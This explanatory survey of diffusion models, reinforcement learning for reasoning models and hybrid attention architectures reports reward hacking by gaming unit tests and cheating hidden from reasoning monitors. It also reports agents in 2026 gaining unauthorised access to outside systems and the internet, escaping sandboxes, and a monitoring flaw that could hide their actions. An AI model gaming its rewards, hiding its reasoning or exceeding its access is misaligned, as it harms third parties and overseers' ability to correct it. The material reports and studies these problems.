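By late 2023, Stability AI had a model that could generate a usable image from a text prompt in one to four steps, compared with about 50 for its predecessor. Its training brought back the adversarial objective used in GANs. Distillation can also correct for some faults in the training data. In *Denoising Score Distillation* (2025), a one-step generator trained only on noisy CIFAR-10 images produced clean images with an FID of 4.77 (lower is better), compared with 127.22 for the noisy training images.

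### Video

A video model must keep a face or a coffee cup the same from one frame to the next. If it generated each frame separately, objects would flicker and change shape, so most systems remove the noise from all frames of a clip together. Ho and colleagues' first video model, in 2022, produced 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels.

Meta's Movie Gen (2024) shows why longer clips need so much more computation. It generated 16 seconds of video at 16 frames per second, or 256 frames of roughly 768 × 768 pixels. Compression reduced these to 32 time slices of 48 × 48 tokens, 73,728 in total. Attention makes about 5.4 billion comparisons between these tokens in each layer at each step, compared with 5.3 million for a single slice. The full clip has 32 times as many tokens as one slice, so it needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons and 32 times as much computation in the rest of the network.

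OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024. It could produce up to a minute of video, but OpenAI acknowledged that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere and that glass did not shatter properly. In May 2025 Google's Veo 3 added matching sound to its eight-second clips. Google first charged developers $0.75 per second, or $6 per clip, and cut the price to $0.40 per second within months. Someone who needs ten attempts to get a usable shot pays for all ten, so improving consistency would also reduce the cost.

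### Text

Adding a little noise to a word makes no obvious sense, so diffusion models for text usually hide words instead. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the program picks a fraction t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. A transformer then predicts the masked tokens from all the others, on both sides:

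loss = −(1 / (t × L)) × sum of log(probability of the right token), over the masked tokens

L is the length of the text. Dividing by t stops lightly masked texts from counting for less. Suppose t is 0.5 and the program masks two tokens in a text of four. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills in several at a time, beginning with the easiest to predict.

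Ho and colleagues had already pointed out that if a diffusion model always hides tokens one at a time in a fixed order, training it is the same as training an ordinary next-token model. Researchers who work on text diffusion give up that fixed order in the hope of generating many tokens at once.

*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, reports that LLaDA's accuracy on 15 standard tasks was comparable to that of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. LLaDA reached that accuracy after training on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. LLaDA also did better than GPT-4 at completing a poem backwards. However, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA still trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Alibaba's next-token models. The paper's own model, iLLaDA, has the best average score among the bidirectional diffusion models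 compared.

Some developers convert existing next-token models into diffusion models instead of training from scratch, which lets them reuse pretraining that someone has already paid for. Dream, an earlier diffusion model, was retrained from Qwen2.5. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used conversion to scale text diffusion up to 100 billion parameters.

Commercial systems compete on speed. The start-up Inception Labs launched Mercury, a diffusion model for writing code, in February 2025 and claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, three months later. By Google's own figures, it produced 1,479 tokens per second and slightly beat the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on one coding test (30.9% against 28.5%), but did much worse on a test of graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%).

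Writing several tokens at once is faster, but the tokens may not fit together because the model chooses each one independently of the others. If a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills both blanks at once may write "New Angeles". Filling one blank at a time avoids this but gives up the speed. A next-token model can also save and reuse the keys and values of earlier tokens, while a fully bidirectional model has to recalculate them because each new token changes the context for all the others. Generating text in blocks avoids part of this recalculation. Diffusion's speed advantage may also shrink in a busy data centre, where a next-token model keeps the chips occupied by serving many users at once.

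Hardware is less of an obstacle to text diffusion models than competition from next-token models. The diffusion models are transformers, so they run on the chips that companies already use. In image generation, diffusion avoided a problem with GANs, which were hard to train on varied images even with more compute. Next-token models have no comparable weakness, and laboratories have spent years refining the software that trains and serves them. Next-token models are also easier to train with reinforcement learning, because they give the exact probability of a complete answer, which a masked diffusion model can only estimate.

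A shortage of text could make diffusion models more competitive with next-token models. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* cites studies in which diffusion models did better when both kinds were trained repeatedly on a limited amount of data, probably because each pass hides different words and so gives the network a new prediction task. The gain requires many more passes, and therefore more compute, so it is useful mainly to laboratories that have run out of text but still have spare computing capacity.

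## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models, 2022 to 2026

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Laboratories train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations and coding exercises. According to Yao, earlier agents lacked the knowledge of the world that pretraining supplies. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024, and by the following spring Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek all had one. The bottleneck has changed several times since, and for part of August and September 2026 it was running the training safely.

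### Learning from checked answers

The usual procedure, RL with verifiable rewards, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group. An attempt's advantage measures how far it beat or missed that average.
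4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024. Its formula is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in the successful attempt receives the same 1.73, even in passages where the model went wrong and corrected itself, so only averaging over many attempts separates the steps that help from those that don't.

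Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves memory and compute. It also limits how much one batch can change the model. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the token. Once the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, a ratio of 1.2, GRPO stops pushing it up.

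If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### From self-training to routine use

In *STaR* (March 2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter language model write out its reasoning, trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. This was a simple form of the later reinforcement learning method, but it lacked the negative signal from failed attempts.

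OpenAI's o1 was the breakthrough. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its standard model, GPT-4o, but explained very little about the training. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a description of the method. DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, by RL without any human-written reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

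| Milestone | Event | Date | Months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and working demonstration | STaR | March 2022 | – |
| Breakthrough | OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | 30 |
| Public recipe | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| Routine use | OpenAI sells RL training of o4-mini to outside developers | May 2025 | 4 |

The maturity date is debatable. By then a developer could supply example problems and a scoring rule and leave the rest to OpenAI, or run GRPO from a free software library, but designing a good scoring rule still took skill. If that date is right, the method matured 38 months after it was proposed and only eight months after the breakthrough. Those eight months measure how quickly laboratories could add a new training stage to existing models.

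### A base model that sometimes succeeds

Much of the 30-month wait for o1 probably came from the need for better base models. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts provide any training signal, compared with 81% if it succeeds in 10% of attempts. A laboratory could have bought more chips for RL in 2022, but on hard mathematics it would have used most of them to produce groups in which every attempt failed, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

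Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many attempts. Nvidia researchers reported that longer RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

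Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that both results can occur. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts per model over the full run. Yue's result was the most common. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts.

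The team also used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. This is weak evidence of new skills, because an approach the base model uses in 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16.

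Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same problems, but on many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. This supports Ashvin Nair's doubt that RL generalises beyond the tasks used in training, although some skills did carry over.

### Checkers and suitable problems

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was applied first to mathematics and programming because answers in those subjects are easy to check. Khatri and colleagues checked mathematics with SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and ran code against unit tests. Neither check evaluates the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. For medical advice or legal drafting, laboratories often have a second language model grade the response against a list of criteria. This extends RL to more subjects but brings back the weakness of substitute scores, which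 can rise without the responses getting better.

A checker is also of little use without problems of the right difficulty. As a model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt and learns nothing more from them. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently dropping any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts raised the level at which performance plateaued. A laboratory therefore has to keep finding harder problems whose answers it can still check.

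### Keeping the chips busy

Most of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts. Of the 80 GPUs in one of Khatri's standard runs, 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. Some attempts take far longer than others, so a system that waits for the whole batch leaves many chips idle. If most attempts finish in two minutes and the slowest takes eight, those chips are idle for six minutes. The generating chips are then idle again while the others update the weights.

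Asynchronous systems let generators and trainers work at the same time. In an older arrangement, the generators write a large batch of attempts with one version of the model, and the trainers split it into eight updates. By the last update, the attempts come from a version seven updates old. In the newer PipelineRL, the generators run continuously, receiving each new set of weights immediately and using it to continue their half-written attempts. The trainers wait if they get more than eight updates ahead. Khatri and colleagues found that both arrangements reached a similar final performance, but PipelineRL needed much less compute to reach it.

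Splitting the work between generators and trainers introduces a subtle error, because the two use different kernels, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO divides one of these probabilities by the other, so small rounding differences distort the updates. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 52% to 61%. More chips could not have achieved this, because without the change performance would have levelled off at the lower ceiling.

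### How performance grows with RL compute

In pretraining, laboratories could predict the result of a large run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted the same for RL and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

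R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The last column below follows from the fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Share of total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
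| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 90% |
| Longer reasoning (up to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 34% |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 37% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 74% |

Longer reasoning and larger batches can eventually reach better results than the standard settings, but a team that stopped every run early would have preferred the standard settings. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, another sign of how much RL depends on pretraining.

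The team tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and its prediction closely matched the second half. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the model's performance was flattening near 65%.

Individual design choices are harder to judge. Several raised the ceiling when the team added them to a basic recipe, but removing any one from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling, probably because some of them compensate for the same weaknesses. The forecasts extended only to two to three times the compute used to fit the curves, on problems like those in training. When Cheng and colleagues extended two of their own runs to nearly twice the fitted compute, the curve that levels off better predicted one run, and a straight line against the logarithm of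 compute better predicted the other. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that RL training gives much poorer returns than letting a model think for longer. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, each covering a roughly 100-fold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale. More thinking per question raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take about 100², or 10,000, times as much training. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased by a factor of 10,000.

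Such increases were affordable at first because RL was a tiny part of the budget. The next table sets the cost of pretraining at 1.

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Total cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the last row. Ord concluded that the cheap phase was nearly over and that most further gains would come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for each time someone uses the model.

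His evidence is limited, as he partly acknowledges. It comes mainly from one company's results on one competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. A larger objection is that the slope is specific to one model and recipe. Laboratories have good reason to look for better methods instead of running the same one 10,000 times longer, and the differences between Khatri's recipes show that the method matters.

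Even at Ord's exchange rate, extra RL can pay for itself. He estimates that ten times more RL is worth about three times more thinking, so a model with the extra training could give equally good answers with a third of the tokens. In the table's last row, the extra training costs 9 units and saves two-thirds of the running costs, so it is worthwhile if the company would otherwise spend more than 13.5 times the cost of pretraining on running the model. In the second row, the threshold is 1.35 times the cost of pretraining.

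Khatri's curves have a different shape. The standard run needed only 4.2 times more compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain, but that total was only what one small model could learn from one set of problems, and more compute achieved almost nothing once the model neared that limit. In April 2026 Meta reported that its Muse Spark model improved steadily with each multiplication of RL steps. This matches the pattern Ord describes, in which each further gain takes several times more compute than the last. His argument that a fixed recipe gives poor returns is therefore still strong, but his forecast that RL would stop driving progress depends on how much laboratories can improve the recipe and the base model.

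### Task time horizons

Progress on practical tasks did not slow after Ord's essay. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to these times and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
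| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon.

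METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the series can no longer show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, like the tasks suited to RL training, so the horizon for ordinary office work may be much shorter. The figures also do not isolate the effect of RL, because the models had better pretraining and could use more tokens per task.

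### Environments and slow feedback

Training a model to do hours of work requires an environment for it to work in. A mathematics problem needs only a line of text and an answer, but for an office task, someone has to build a working imitation of, say, a company's accounts and email, write a realistic assignment, and program a reliable way to score the result.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), which draws on interviews with suppliers and laboratories, gives the usual price as $200 to $2,000 per task. By comparison, Khatri's largest run on the small model used about two GPU-hours per problem, or $8 at an assumed $4 per hour. At $1,000 per task, the environments would have cost over a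 hundred times as much as the computing. The price often reflects the scarce time of people who know the job well enough to write a realistic task and a sound check. Language models can draft environments more cheaply, but a person still has to find the mistakes in the scoring.

Long tasks also slow down learning. In Khatri's standard setup, an update took roughly 70 seconds, so the trainers could make about 400 updates during an eight-hour attempt. The team allowed a lag of only eight updates. The trainers would have to wait for the attempt to finish or learn from actions that a much older version of the model had chosen. Running thousands of attempts in parallel produces more feedback but does not make the first result arrive sooner.

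That result may also provide very little information. An agent that fails after eight hours receives a single reward of zero, which doesn't show where it went wrong. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-word prediction. Laboratories can add checks along the way, or train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Neither approach solves the problem for work such as running a business or a biological experiment, where the outcome takes weeks and no simulator can speed it up. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, could draw on such outcomes, but only once they are known.

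### Rewards that a model can game

A scoring program can only reward what it measures. In reward hacking, as Fortune (2026) explains, a model gets the reward in a way its trainers did not intend. Suppose three unit tests check a sorting program. The model earns a reward of 1 whether it writes a proper sorting program or one that recognises the three test cases and prints the expected results.

The group-relative formula can make a rare loophole spread quickly. If one attempt in 16 exploits it and the other 15 fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, more than twice the 1.73 that a single success in a group of four would get. Better models also find more loopholes, so a checker that was good enough for one generation may fail for the next.

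Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect reward hacking, since models often write that they intend to cheat. But in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising such statements during strong RL training could teach a model to cheat without mentioning it. The reasoning is therefore more useful for detection if trainers do not also use it as a training target.

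Reward hacking in a mathematics exercise wastes a training run, but when an agent can run code and reach a network, it may also do damage outside the exercise. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that their RL environments were one source of the unauthorised actions their agents had taken.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents it was evaluating had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

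Anthropic described its own incidents during cybersecurity tests in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that for several weeks the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and that it had resumed most of its RL training by 1 September.

OpenAI paused RL training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

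The bottleneck for the runs on hold was conducting them safely. Better isolation and monitoring allowed them to restart, which more chips or environments would not have done. OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also adds a permanent compute requirement, which the company estimates at roughly 20% of the compute used by the model activity it covers. In a cluster like Khatri's, with 64 of 80 GPUs generating attempts, that would mean about 13 extra GPUs.

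The effect on overall progress is less clear. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI says the first did not halt all research. A company can also choose to ignore this constraint, unlike a shortage of chips. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

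Outsiders have only begun to check whether the new safeguards are good enough. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

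## State-space models and other alternatives to attention, 2020 to 2026

A state-space model is a recurrent network that can be trained in parallel. It keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, so each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas attention takes more computation per token as the text grows. Linear attention (2020) and S4 (2021), an influential early state-space model, were both meant to remove that growth. The transformer was already the standard architecture for language by then, and neither method replaced it. But several large open models from 2025 and 2026 replace about three-quarters of their attention layers with linear layers of this kind.

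### A recurrence that runs in parallel

A state-space model updates its state h with each input x and reads an output y from it:

h(t) = A × h(t − 1) + B × x(t)

y(t) = C × h(t)

In a state-space model, the matrix A sets how much of the old state survives, B sets how the input enters, and C sets what the model reads out. Older recurrent networks also passed the state through a nonlinear function at every step, so the program had to compute the steps one after another. State-space models omit that function from the state update, which lets the program merge steps.

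Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.5, B and C are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6. The states are then 4, 4 and 8. The program can also calculate the 8 directly from the inputs, as 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6. Those weights depend only on A, B and C, so S4 calculates them once and applies them to the whole text as one long convolution. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford trained S4 this way and used the step-by-step form only to generate output.

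Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, lets the update depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and ignore a filler word. Because the weights then change from text to text, the convolution no longer works, and Mamba merges neighbouring steps instead. In the example, the first two steps are "halve the state and add 4" and "halve it and add 2", which together make "quarter it and add 4". A GPU can merge many pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, so 1,024 tokens need about ten rounds.

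Linear attention arrives at nearly the same recurrence by modifying attention. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues removed the softmax, which lets the program add each key and value into one table as it reads. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes that table as a fixed-size recurrent state.

### Cost at two lengths

In a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, attention needs roughly n² × 4,096 multiplications for n tokens. A linear layer with 128 state values for each of those numbers needs about 2 × n × 4,096 × 128, half to update the state and half to read it.

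| Text length | Attention | Linear recurrence | Rest of a standard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 17 billion | 2 billion | 412 billion |
| 131,072 tokens | 70 trillion | 0.14 trillion | 26 trillion |

The text in the second row is 64 times longer, which increases the arithmetic for attention 4,096-fold and for the recurrence 64-fold. At 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could handle, attention makes up only 4% of the layer's arithmetic, so replacing it could save very little. At 131,072 tokens, it makes up 73%. Much of the case for replacing attention therefore emerged only when people wanted to process long texts.

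### Long memory, then a kernel

The early models lacked a stable way to remember earlier inputs. If A, the factor that multiplies the state at each step, is 0.9, an input's weight shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000 steps. If A is 1.1, the weight grows to about 10⁴¹. In 2020 Gu and colleagues derived a matrix called HiPPO that makes the state a running approximation of the whole input history. The S4 paper reports that replacing a random matrix with HiPPO raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%. Calculating with HiPPO was slow and numerically unstable until the S4 paper introduced an easier form of it. S4 was the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, a test of whether a path joins two points in an image of 16,384 pixels.

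More compute would not have solved that problem, and Mamba's next problem was also one of programming, because ordinary code would have spent most of its time moving intermediate states to and from memory. Gu and Dao wrote a kernel that, like FlashAttention, works in the GPU's fast memory, and measured it running up to 40 times as fast as a standard version. They reported that Mamba matched transformers about twice its size and generated text five times as fast. Their largest model had under 3 billion parameters, though, so the results were only weak evidence of how Mamba would perform at the sizes companies were selling.

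### Exact recall

By then researchers had found that state-space models were poor at recalling earlier tokens, a weakness that no faster kernel could fix. In late 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested small models on artificial sequences in which the model had to repeat the token that had earlier followed a marker. Attention got every case right, while a version of S4 got about 36% right. They designed a layer that solved the task, but their best language model, an early hybrid, still kept two attention layers.

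In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues compared attention with gated convolutions, close relatives of S4, on real text. They traced 82% of the difference in prediction quality to tokens that could be recalled from earlier in the same text. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled such tokens better than a convolutional one with 1.4 billion. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book was long enough, a small transformer beat a Mamba model several times its size.

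The cause is the state's fixed size. Linear attention stores each value in a table under a key, and a table with keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 entries without overlap. Further entries blur the earlier ones. A large model has many such tables (64 in each linear layer of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to its model card), but a long document contains far more facts than they can keep distinct.

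Better update rules use the space more efficiently. Suppose a text gives Anna's room as 4 and later corrects it to 7. Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so a lookup returns 11. The delta rule looks up the 4 first and adds only the difference, so the lookup returns 7. A gate also lets old entries fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combined the delta rule and a gate in a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which extends an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet. Linear attention had previously done worse than ordinary attention even on short texts, and *Kimi Linear* credits these two changes with narrowing the gap.

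Linear models have not closed the gap with attention on recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) still treats retrieval from about 4,000 tokens of background text as a test that they have yet to pass. Its accuracy measurements cannot show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to retrieve it.

### Hybrids

A hybrid model keeps a few attention layers for exact lookups and uses linear-time layers for the rest. Nvidia researchers tested this design in 2024 with 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with four attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tests.

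| Model | Developer | Date | Linear layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | Ant Group | October 2025 | 7 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Ant Group | October 2025 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 3 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts a test that partly led to the choice of three. Moonshot varied the ratio and measured perplexity, a next-token prediction score where lower is better.

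| Linear layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The differences are at most about 2%, so the choice depends largely on the resources each ratio requires. A ratio of one predicts about as well as a ratio of three but needs twice as many attention layers. The best ratio may also depend on scale. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring models, found that hybrids reached a lower training loss than pure attention for the same compute, and that a ratio of seven worked well with large compute budgets.

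With three linear layers out of four, only a quarter of the layers store keys and values for every token, which explains why Zhang and colleagues report using up to 75% less memory for them. They also report up to six times faster generation at a million tokens, and better scores than full attention after identical training. The identical training makes this comparison better evidence than most, although it comes from the developer and from a model with only 3 billion parameters active per token.

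Claims for the bigger models are harder to interpret. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the 397-billion-parameter model generates text 3.5 times as fast as the older Qwen3-235B with 32,000 tokens of context, and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. Qwen3.5 also activates fewer parameters per token and differs in other ways, but those differences should affect speed about equally at both lengths. The attention design is therefore probably why the advantage roughly doubles with the longer context.

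Kimi claims that K3, a hybrid model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. That figure covers every change, including new training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the linear-attention layers. K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the best models. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that in July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

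### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese company, built two large hybrid models and then abandoned the design. One of them, *MiniMax-M1*, a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, used a form of linear attention called lightning attention and could process a million tokens of input. Its successor, M2, released in October 2025, used ordinary attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the change in a blog post.

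The hybrid matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining facts from different places). The team then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but nobody knew whether passing would still indicate good multi-hop reasoning in a bigger model. Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, calls the limits of evaluation the real bottleneck. Harder tasks require far more compute to distinguish a real difference between two designs from chance, which is a problem for a method meant to save compute.

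Neither the post nor the later technical report gives scores for the abandoned linear hybrid. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does give detailed results for another shortcut, sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. On one retrieval test, the windowed model matched full attention at 32,000 tokens (both scored 99.0), but at 128,000 it scored 72.0 and full attention scored 90.0. This supports MiniMax's general concern that short tests miss damage to long-range performance. It is not evidence against linear layers, because they carry information over any distance, though imperfectly.

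Moonshot reported its success in the same month. Unlike Moonshot's linear layers, MiniMax's had neither the delta rule nor gates that respond to the text, and its model had fewer attention layers for its size. Either difference could explain the disagreement. So could the smaller size of Moonshot's test model, since MiniMax saw the problem only at scale. K3 makes the size explanation less likely, but Moonshot has not published a full-attention model of K3's size for comparison.

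Adding attention layers may not fully solve the problem. The hybrids trained for *Physics of Language Models* did not become reliable at two-hop reasoning at any share of attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that for one kind of multi-step lookup, adding linear-attention layers cannot make up for missing full-attention layers. The proof covers only a single pass through the network, and a reasoning model that writes down intermediate results can spread the steps over many passes.

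### Serving software

Sun also objected that companies could not yet run linear layers cheaply. In theory, these layers cost less than attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many designs were slowed by memory access, lost accuracy when their state was stored in fewer bits, and lacked prefix caching.

Prefix caching saves work when many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. With attention, the server keeps the keys and values of each token and reuses those for the tokens that match. A recurrent layer has only its current state, so the server needs a copy of that state from the point where two requests diverge. Copies are large, so servers saved one only every few thousand tokens. If the interval was 4,096 tokens and two requests shared their first 4,000, the server had to process the second request from the beginning.

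vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source serving program, changed its core memory management to fix this for K3. It can now save a state partway through a block and match shared text in much smaller units. Moonshot's engineers contributed much of the work. An academic group with a new architecture and no product would have had trouble getting the same help.

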